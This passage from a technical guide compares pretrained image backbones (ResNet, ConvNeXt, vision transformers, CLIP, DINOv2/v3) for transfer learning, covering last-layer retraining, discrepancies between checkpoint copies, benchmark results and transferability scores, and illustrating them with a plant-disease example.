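Waterbirds may be an easy case because ImageNet has many classes of birds, so the checkpoint probably had good bird features before any training on the new task. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried the method on skin lesions in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*. In their data, nearly half of the images of benign lesions include a coloured patch on the patient's skin, and no image of a malignant one does. To test all four combinations of lesion type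 and patch, they pasted patches onto some of the malignant images. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 in per cent.

| Group | Original head | Retrained head |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, with patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch pasted on | 65.0 | 98.6 |
| All test images | 90.1 | 87.4 |

With the new head, the network missed far fewer cancers but raised more false alarms about harmless lesions without patches. In both classes, it was more accurate on images with a patch than on those without one, possibly because it learned to tell the pasted patches from the real ones, which would be a new spurious correlation. Training the new head on only 240 balanced images may also have contributed to the false alarms.

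Le and colleagues looked at which parts of an image individual features responded to. Some features responded only to the lesion, and the new head could keep these. Others responded only to the patch, and it could drop them. But some responded to the lesion when it was alone and switched to the patch when one was present, and a linear head can't separate those two uses. This also helps explain why a frozen backbone kept some of its bias towards the yellow square even with balanced target data.

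Some researchers had reported that retraining the head helps even on data as unbalanced as the original training set, which would spare users from labelling groups. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) examined this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. The features of their ResNet-50s didn't show neural collapse, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. This counted against their first hypothesis, which was that the training features of each class collapse around its majority group, so a head fitted to fresh images might be fairer.

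They then varied the balance of both datasets, from minority groups one twentieth the size of the majority groups to groups of equal size. Retraining the head clearly helped only when the new data were better balanced than the original training data, and it did harm when they were worse balanced. The methods that had succeeded earlier improved the balance indirectly, for example by giving more weight to images that were difficult for the network.

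The pathologist would therefore need to know what to balance. If she had photographed most of her diseased leaves on a laboratory bench and most of her healthy ones outdoors, she could photograph a few dozen of each in both places and refit the head in seconds. If accuracy stayed low in one group, she would have to fine-tune the backbone as well.

### Different networks under one name

Copies of the same pre-trained network can differ in reported accuracy depending on where a user downloads them. *Discrepancies among Pre-trained Deep Neural Networks* (Montes, Peerapatanapokin and colleagues, 2022) compared 36 image classification networks across four public collections. For 12 of the 35 networks with published ImageNet accuracies, the best and worst copies differed by more than 0.96 percentage points. ResNet-152 had 76.6% accuracy in Keras and 78.31% in PyTorch. PyTorch's smaller ResNet-101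 had 77.37%, so a user who chose Keras's ResNet-152 instead got a slower and less accurate network. The researchers took the accuracies from the collections without remeasuring them, so differences in testing may explain part of the gaps.

Some copies also differ in design. Keras and the ONNX Model Zoo both offer a 50-layer ResNet V2, the version with pre-activation blocks. The Keras copy departs from the original design by reducing the resolution at different points and adding pooling to some shortcuts. It needs 3.49 billion operations per image instead of 4.12 billion, and is slightly more accurate (76.0% compared with 75.81%). These differences only matter when someone tries to reproduce a result or reads features from a particular layer, because the two copies don't match.

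Copies can also require different inputs. The original ResNet V2 takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, but the copies in Google's TensorFlow Model Garden take 299 by 299. The larger images have 78% more pixels, which accounts for most of the extra computation that Montes and colleagues measured. Differences in colour format are easier to miss. PyTorch's ResNet-50 takes red, green and blue values on a small, standardised scale, while the original Keras weights require blue first and values on a scale of about 255. A network that receives the wrong format still returns 2,048 plausible-looking numbers and no error message. Training a new head on these numbers may hide the mistake, because the network still works, but less accurately than it should. The pathologist can check the format by classifying a few photographs of ordinary objects with the original head before replacing it.

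Someone could tamper with a checkpoint before publishing it, and programs built on it could inherit the changes. Programs built on the same popular checkpoint may also share its weaknesses, so they could all fail on the same images.

### The people in the photographs

Users also inherit questions about how the source images were obtained. Most ImageNet classes aren't kinds of people, but many of the photographs happen to include people, who weren't asked when the pictures were collected from Flickr and search engines. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) marked the faces in the dataset, obscured them and trained several networks on the result. Overall accuracy fell by at most 1.0%. The features transferred as well as those learned from the original images to recognising objects, recognising scenes, detecting objects and classifying face attributes.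 The result for face attributes is surprising, because the networks had been trained without clear faces. A user would apparently lose very little by choosing a checkpoint trained on images with obscured faces.

ImageNet's terms of access allow only non-commercial research and education, even if faces in the photographs are obscured. Yet companies can download weights trained on the images as easily as anyone else. Whether the restriction also covers the weights is a legal question, and users can seldom find the answer on a checkpoint's download page.

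## How ResNets compare with later backbones

The pathologist could also start from a newer backbone. Since 2020, researchers have released backbones that use different layers, larger training sets or other training tasks. Most of them change several of these at once, so it is hard to tell how much of their advantage comes from the architecture.

### From convolutions to attention and back

A vision transformer replaces convolutions with an operation called attention. It typically cuts a 224 × 224 photograph into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector. Each layer then computes three new vectors for every patch, called its query, key and value, and mixes the values:

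output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

The rows of Q, K and V are the patches' queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The softmax turns each patch's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Even in the first layer, a patch with a brown spot can therefore use information from a similar spot on the far side of the leaf, whereas a ResNet needs many small filters in succession to connect the two.

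The drawback of attention is the amount of computation it needs on large images. A photograph split into 196 patches has 38,416 pairs of patches. Doubling its height and width gives 784 patches and 614,656 pairs, 16 times as many, while the computation for a convolution only quadruples. Swin transformers avoid this by limiting attention to small windows. They also merge neighbouring patches between stages, which gives them feature maps at several resolutions, as in a ResNet.

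Transformers kept the shortcut connection. The layers in *ViT-5* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compute x + λF(x), where λ is a learned multiplier for each channel. With this multiplier and several other refinements, mostly from language models, the medium-sized ViT-5 reached 84.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83.8% for the best earlier plain transformer.

ConvNeXt, from 2022, is a ResNet rebuilt with ideas from transformers. It still has four stages of residual blocks, but its spatial filters are wider and each covers only one channel. In the first stage of ConvNeXt-T, the version closest in size to ResNet-50, a layer of 7×7 filters on 96 channels has 4,704 weights, while an ordinary 3×3 layer would have 82,944. The 1×1 layers widen the features to 384 channels and then narrow them again, the reverse of a ResNet bottleneck. ConvNeXt also replaces batch normalisation with layer normalisation,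 which uses only values from the current image, so users don't have to account for stored ImageNet averages.

ConvNeXt-T reaches 82.1% accuracy on ImageNet with 29 million weights. That is six points above PyTorch's older ResNet-50 checkpoint and 1.2 points above the newer one, which was trained with a better recipe. The better recipe alone closes nearly four fifths of the gap.

### Training on captions and unlabelled images

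CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from images and their captions instead of class labels. One network computes features for the images and another for the captions. For a batch of N pairs, let s_nm be the cosine between the features of image n and caption m. The loss for the images is

loss = −(1/N) Σ_n log [exp(s_nn/τ) / Σ_m exp(s_nm/τ)],

and a second term swaps the roles of images and captions. This is softmax cross-entropy with every caption in the batch as a class, so the network never works from a fixed list of 1,000. The original CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs and came with both ResNet and transformer image encoders.

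CLIP's features can be useful even for images that look nothing like photographs. *Vision-Language Model-Based Phase-OTDR Event Classification* (2026) turns vibrations along an optical fibre into coloured spectrograms and classifies them with a frozen CLIP transformer. With 16 labelled examples of each of six events, this method reached 90.2% accuracy, compared with 94.0% for an earlier convolutional network trained from scratch on the full training set.

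Meta trained DINOv2 (2023) and DINOv3 (2025) without labels or captions. Both build on a method called DINO, in which a network learns to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself on different crops of the same photograph. DINOv2 used 142 million images and DINOv3 about 1.7 billion. The largest DINOv3 network has about 7 billion weights. Meta trained smaller transformers and ConvNeXts to imitate it, but did not release a DINOv3 ResNet.

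### Battle of the Backbones

The main controlled comparison of older and newer backbones is *Battle of the Backbones* (2023). In more than 1,500 training runs, Goldblum, Souri and colleagues tested public checkpoints of ResNets, ConvNeXts, plain transformers and SwinV2, along with the encoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Some were trained with labels, some with captions and some on unlabelled images. The tests covered classification, object detection, segmentation, performance on images unlike the training data, and retrieval (finding pictures of the same thing by comparing frozen features). Every backbone got an equally large search for good settings. Except in the retrieval tests, which included some larger networks, only the Stable Diffusion encoder had more weights than ConvNeXt-Base, which has 89 million.

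To combine results in different units, they converted each score x to

z = (x − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all backbones in that test. They then averaged the z-scores. The overall winner was a ConvNeXt-Base trained on the labels of ImageNet-21k, followed by a SwinV2-Base trained on the same dataset and a CLIP transformer. Among backbones with fewer than 30 million weights, the top three were ConvNeXt-T, SwinV2-T and a small transformer trained with DINO. ResNet-50 was not among them.

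A model's z-score also depends on which other models are tested. Suppose three detectors score 42.5, 44.4 and 27.3. The first has a z-score of 0.58, but without the third its z-score would be −1, although its own result is the same. The individual results are therefore more informative than the ranking. The table shows six small backbones, all trained on ImageNet-1k images. The first three columns of results give accuracy in per cent after fine-tuning, and the last two give average precision for detection on COCO.

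| Backbone and training | CIFAR-100 | Aircraft | Satellite images | COCO, fine-tuned | COCO, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labels | 84.7 | 55.3 | 98.3 | 46.6 | 42.5 |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 86.5 | 74.1 | 98.7 | 45.4 | 44.6 |
| ViT-Small, labels | 89.5 | 61.7 | 95.5 | 48.2 | 27.3 |
| ViT-Small, DINO | 90.0 | 48.2 | 89.1 | 48.2 | 33.6 |
| SwinV2-T, labels | 89.5 | 68.7 | 98.9 | 50.2 | 36.9 |
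| ConvNeXt-T, labels | 89.9 | 70.0 | 95.7 | 49.9 | 44.4 |

The newer architectures did better than the ResNets on CIFAR-100 and, after fine-tuning, on COCO. With the backbone frozen, both ResNets beat all the transformers on COCO, and the DINO ResNet matched ConvNeXt-T. Part of the ResNets' lead over the transformers may come from the detector. For plain transformers, the researchers built the feature pyramid from the last feature map alone, which they acknowledge is worse than using a pyramid designed for transformers.

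The aircraft column is the least reliable. Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned an older network for 20,000 steps and reached 89.0% on aircraft, far above any figure here. Goldblum and colleagues fine-tuned for 100 passes over about 3,000 training images, with 1,024 images per step, so each network took only 300 to 400 steps. Their aircraft figures probably measure how quickly a network adapts more than how accurate it eventually becomes.

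ResNets also did well when the detector had to work on a new kind of image. The researchers trained detectors to find cars in video-game scenes and tested them on photographs of real streets. The detector with a frozen ResNet-50 reached an average precision of 52.4 at an overlap threshold of 0.5, close to the best frozen result of 53.9, from the much larger ConvNeXt-Base. Fine-tuning lowered the ResNet's score to 46.5, which fits the evidence that fine-tuning can damage features needed for unfamiliar images.

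In a separate test of very small backbones, ResNet-18 came last overall, behind EfficientNet-B0 and RegNetX-400MF. It was the best of the three for detection and segmentation, though it has about twice as many weights as either of the others.

### Separating the architecture from the data

The overall winner differs from a standard ResNet-50 in architecture, size, training recipe and data. Goldblum and colleagues say an exact like-for-like comparison was infeasible because different methods came with different datasets and architectures, but some pairs in their results come closer to one. The table gives mean average precision for retrieval, which is higher when the correct images are ranked nearer the top.

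| Backbone | Trained on | Birds | Toys and household objects | Oxford buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k labels | 18.8 | 41.6 | 25.6 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | ImageNet-1k labels | 20.6 | 52.1 | 26.7 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | ImageNet-21k labels | 62.5 | 69.4 | 42.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 400 million captions | 15.4 | 48.1 | 24.1 |
| ResNet-50x64 | 400 million captions | 42.3 | 85.4 | 41.9 |
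| ViT-Base | 2.3 billion captions | 40.3 | 81.1 | 44.8 |

Replacing ResNet-50 with a ConvNeXt more than three times its size, trained on the same data, improved retrieval of birds and buildings by less than two points. Training that ConvNeXt on ImageNet-21k improved retrieval by 42 points for birds and 16 for buildings. Part of the gain for birds comes from overlap, since the larger dataset has many more bird classes, but that can't explain the gain for buildings.

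The CLIP rows show that captions alone don't guarantee better features. On birds and buildings, the ordinary CLIP ResNet-50 did worse than the ResNet-50 trained on labels. The enlarged ResNet-50x64, which needs roughly 64 times as much computation, was on a par with the CLIP transformer despite training on fewer captions. A residual network can evidently produce features as good as a transformer's for these tasks if it is very large.

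Goldblum and colleagues also attribute the lead of supervised backbones over self-supervised ones mainly to larger labelled datasets, because the self-supervised ones did better at classification and retrieval when the datasets were of similar size. Supervised backbones stayed ahead in detection and segmentation. The researchers expected transformers to gain more than convolutional networks from larger models and datasets. DINOv2 and DINOv3 both involved scaling up transformers and their training data, but neither was in the comparison.

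### Newer encoders on the same task

Newer encoders beat ResNets most clearly on tasks where the user has almost no labelled data. In *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (2025), a system has to spot defective manufactured products after seeing one normal example. Its AUC was 96.1% with DINOv3 features, 95.2% with DINOv2, 79.0% with CLIP and 73.1% with a wide ResNet. The researchers designed the method around the newer encoders, which may widen the gap but probably doesn't explain all 23 points between DINOv3 and the ResNet. CLIP's poor result also shows that pre-training on a huge dataset isn't enough. *Data-Efficient Surgical Phase Segmentation in Small-Incision Cataract Surgery* (2026) likewise reports better average results on surgical video with DINOv3 than with ResNet-50.

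A second large gap is less convincing. In *Open Horizons*, Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on six CIFAR-10 classes and measured how well frozen backbones could flag images from the other four as unknown. The best AUC was 64.6% for ResNet-50, 70.6% for ConvNeXt-T and 88.0% for a CLIP transformer. One of the four scoring methods gave 48.1% for ResNet-50, which is worse than guessing and suggests a problem with the set-up. They describe ResNet-50's input as 32 × 32 pixels, and at that size its last feature map has a single position. If CLIP received the same images enlarged to its usual 224 × 224, the difference in resolution could explain much of the gap.

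The choice of ResNet checkpoint can also bias comparisons with later backbones. *Beyond Resolution* (2026), a study of retrieval, includes both a ResNet-50 with 25 million weights and a DINOv2 transformer with 303 million. For the ResNet-50, it uses PyTorch's newer checkpoint, whose frozen features are probably worse for unrelated tasks than the older checkpoint's.

Industrial inspection is a better test of the pre-training itself. ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights is still the conventional choice there, according to Gharbage, Teulière and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection*. They took one architecture, ConvNeXt-T, and compared ImageNet weights with DINOv3 weights on four datasets:

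- For ordinary photographs of steel surfaces and rubber rings, and for aerial images, DINOv3 had no clear advantage with a frozen backbone. After full fine-tuning it learned faster and ended up more accurate.
- For X-rays of metal castings, ImageNet weights were better with both frozen and fine-tuned backbones.

The X-ray result comes from a single dataset with 706 training images, and the researchers didn't tune the settings for each dataset. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a network trained on a thousand times as many images will be better on every kind of image. Leaf photographs are much closer to the first group, so DINOv3 is worth trying if the pathologist plans to fine-tune.

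For frozen features, the training method can matter more than the age of the model. Kargın (*Which Dwarf Is This?*, 2026) tested 13 transformers on 1,691 photographs of 306 bronze dwarf statues in Wrocław, many of them nearly identical. The task was to find another photograph of the same statue. DINOv3 got 94.4% right, the original DINO from 2021 got 92.0%, and a transformer trained on ImageNet-21k labels got 89.4%. The older, coarser version of CLIP got 82.9%, and MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches, got 46.8%.

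Kargın then removed every other photograph taken by the same person as the test photograph. DINOv3 fell to 85.2% and CLIP to 54.1%, partly because fewer reference photographs were left. Testing on leaves that someone else photographed could distinguish between the pathologist's candidates in the same way.

### Accuracy against time and memory

A better encoder may be too slow for the device that has to run it. Nishikawa (2026), in *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification*, looked for the fastest way to tell six birds of prey apart on a small computer at a wind farm. He trained six architectures at 14 image sizes, with 30 runs of each, and picked the fastest combination that reached a given accuracy on validation images.

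| Accuracy target (%) | Network chosen | Image width (pixels) | Test accuracy (%) | Time per bird (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | ResNet-50 | 112 | 89.8 | 1.85 |
| 93 | ResNet-50 | 224 | 92.1 | 3.08 |
| 95 | DINOv2-L | 144 | 96.3 | 12.70 |

ResNet-50 beat MobileNetV4 and EfficientNet-B0, both designed for speed, in the first two rows. Moving from the second row to the third halves the errors but takes four times as long. That may be acceptable at the wind farm, because the system classifies each bird at most four times. All the accuracies may be somewhat too high, since the dataset includes video frames and Nishikawa split it by image, so similar frames may appear in both the training and test sets.

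The large transformers also produced values of up to 360,000, but small devices often store numbers in half precision, which can't represent values above 65,504. One network converted to half precision gave the same output for 1,881 of 1,882 test images. Nishikawa fixed this by keeping only the affected parts in full precision.

ConvNeXt needs a smaller increase in computation. *Real-Time Localisation of Dorsal Anatomical Regions on Dairy Cows* (2026) describes a system, trained on 406 images, that marks points on cows' backs. Processing a frame took 13.8 milliseconds with ResNet-18 and 26.4 with ConvNeXt-T, both well within the 90 milliseconds between frames. ConvNeXt-T placed 90.5% of points within the tolerance and ResNet-18 placed 75.3%, but ConvNeXt-T had its own training recipe. It failed in three of six runs under the recipe that the other backbones shared. A ResNet is easier to train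 on a few hundred images with ordinary settings, though the comparison doesn't show how much ResNet-18 would have gained from its own recipe.

Where training memory is the limit, ResNet-50 is not the economical choice. *Memory as the Backbone* (2026) compares backbones in one segmentation system.

| Backbone | Weights in backbone (millions) | Weights in whole system (millions) | Training memory (GiB) | Mean overlap (%) |
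|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 41.5 | 14.3 | 38.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 66.5 | 22.5 | 41.7 |
| Swin-T | 27.5 | 59.9 | 19.9 | 44.0 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 27.8 | 60.2 | 18.7 | 45.0 |
| ViT-S | 21.7 | 53.5 | 29.4 | 42.5 |

ConvNeXt-T was more accurate than ResNet-50 and used less memory. It has more weights, but the whole segmentation system built on it has fewer, probably because it passes only 768 channels to the segmentation layers, while ResNet-50 passes 2,048. All five systems used similar amounts of computation, between 220 and 249 billion operations, so most of it must take place outside the backbone.

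Models in the DINOv3 family vary widely in the compute and memory they need. *FOVI* (2026) reports 79.4% validation accuracy for one of the smallest transformers, at 6 billion operations per image, and 87.1% for one of the largest, at 172 billion. Training on batches of 64 images took 4.1 gigabytes of memory for the smaller model and 40.1 for the larger.

### Choosing without training every candidate

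Fine-tuning a dozen backbones properly takes a lot of computation, so researchers have devised transferability scores, which try to predict from a quick calculation how well each candidate will do. One is LEEP, which Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues proposed in 2020. It uses the checkpoint's original head:

1. Run each of the n target images through the network and record θ_z(x), the probability it gives to each source class z.
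2. For each target class y, add up θ_z(x) over the images of that class and divide by n. This gives P(y, z), and dividing by the sum over all target classes gives P(y | z).
3. Predict the target labels from the source classes and average the log probability of the correct ones:

LEEP = (1/n) Σ_i log [Σ_z P(y_i | z) θ_z(x_i)].

Suppose the pathologist has two healthy and two diseased leaves, and the network has only two classes, cabbage and beetle. It gives cabbage a probability of 0.8 for each healthy leaf and 0.2 for each diseased one. P(healthy, cabbage) is (0.8 + 0.8)/4 = 0.4 and P(diseased, cabbage) is 0.1, so P(healthy | cabbage) is 0.8. Similarly, P(healthy | beetle) is 0.2. A healthy leaf's predicted probability of being labelled healthy is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The diseased leaves also get 0.68 for the correct label, so LEEP is log 0.68, or −0.39. Guessing with a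 probability of 0.5 for each label would give −0.69.

Suppose a second network gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. Its LEEP is log 0.52, or −0.65, barely better than guessing, yet a new head could separate the four leaves perfectly with either network. LEEP is lower here because the probabilities are closer to even. Label smoothing also has this effect on probabilities, so the score partly measures the training recipe.

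LEEP also needs a source classifier, which many newer backbones lack. *CanViT* (2026) notes that only the largest DINOv3 transformer came with an ImageNet head. LogME, which You, Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021, needs no source classifier because it works on the features. It measures how probable the target labels are under a linear model, averaged over the model's possible weights.

In *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022) built 715,000 variations of the usual experiment for comparing transferability scores and found that small changes in the set-up changed which score looked best. Averaged over many experiments, LogME was best at choosing source datasets for segmentation, and a variant of LEEP that needs no source head was best at choosing architectures for classification. A year later, Chaves, Bissoto and colleagues tested seven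 scores on three medical applications and found none that was consistently reliable.

With a few thousand images, the pathologist can skip the scores and train linear probes, because running 2,000 photographs through even a large backbone takes minutes. But probes predict fine-tuned accuracy poorly when the candidates have different architectures. On COCO, Goldblum and colleagues' ViT-Small was 15 points behind ResNet-50 when frozen and 1.6 points ahead after fine-tuning. She could use probes to pick the best convolutional network and the best transformer that her phones can run, then fine-tune both.

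Even when models are fully trained, the difference between them can be too small to show which is better. In Nishikawa's experiment, ResNet-50 met the 93% target with an average validation accuracy of 93.02% over 30 runs. Leaving out one run lowered the average to 92.98%, and under his rule the choice then changed to a DINOv2 transformer that takes three times as long. If the pathologist's last two candidates differ by that little, she can use the faster one.
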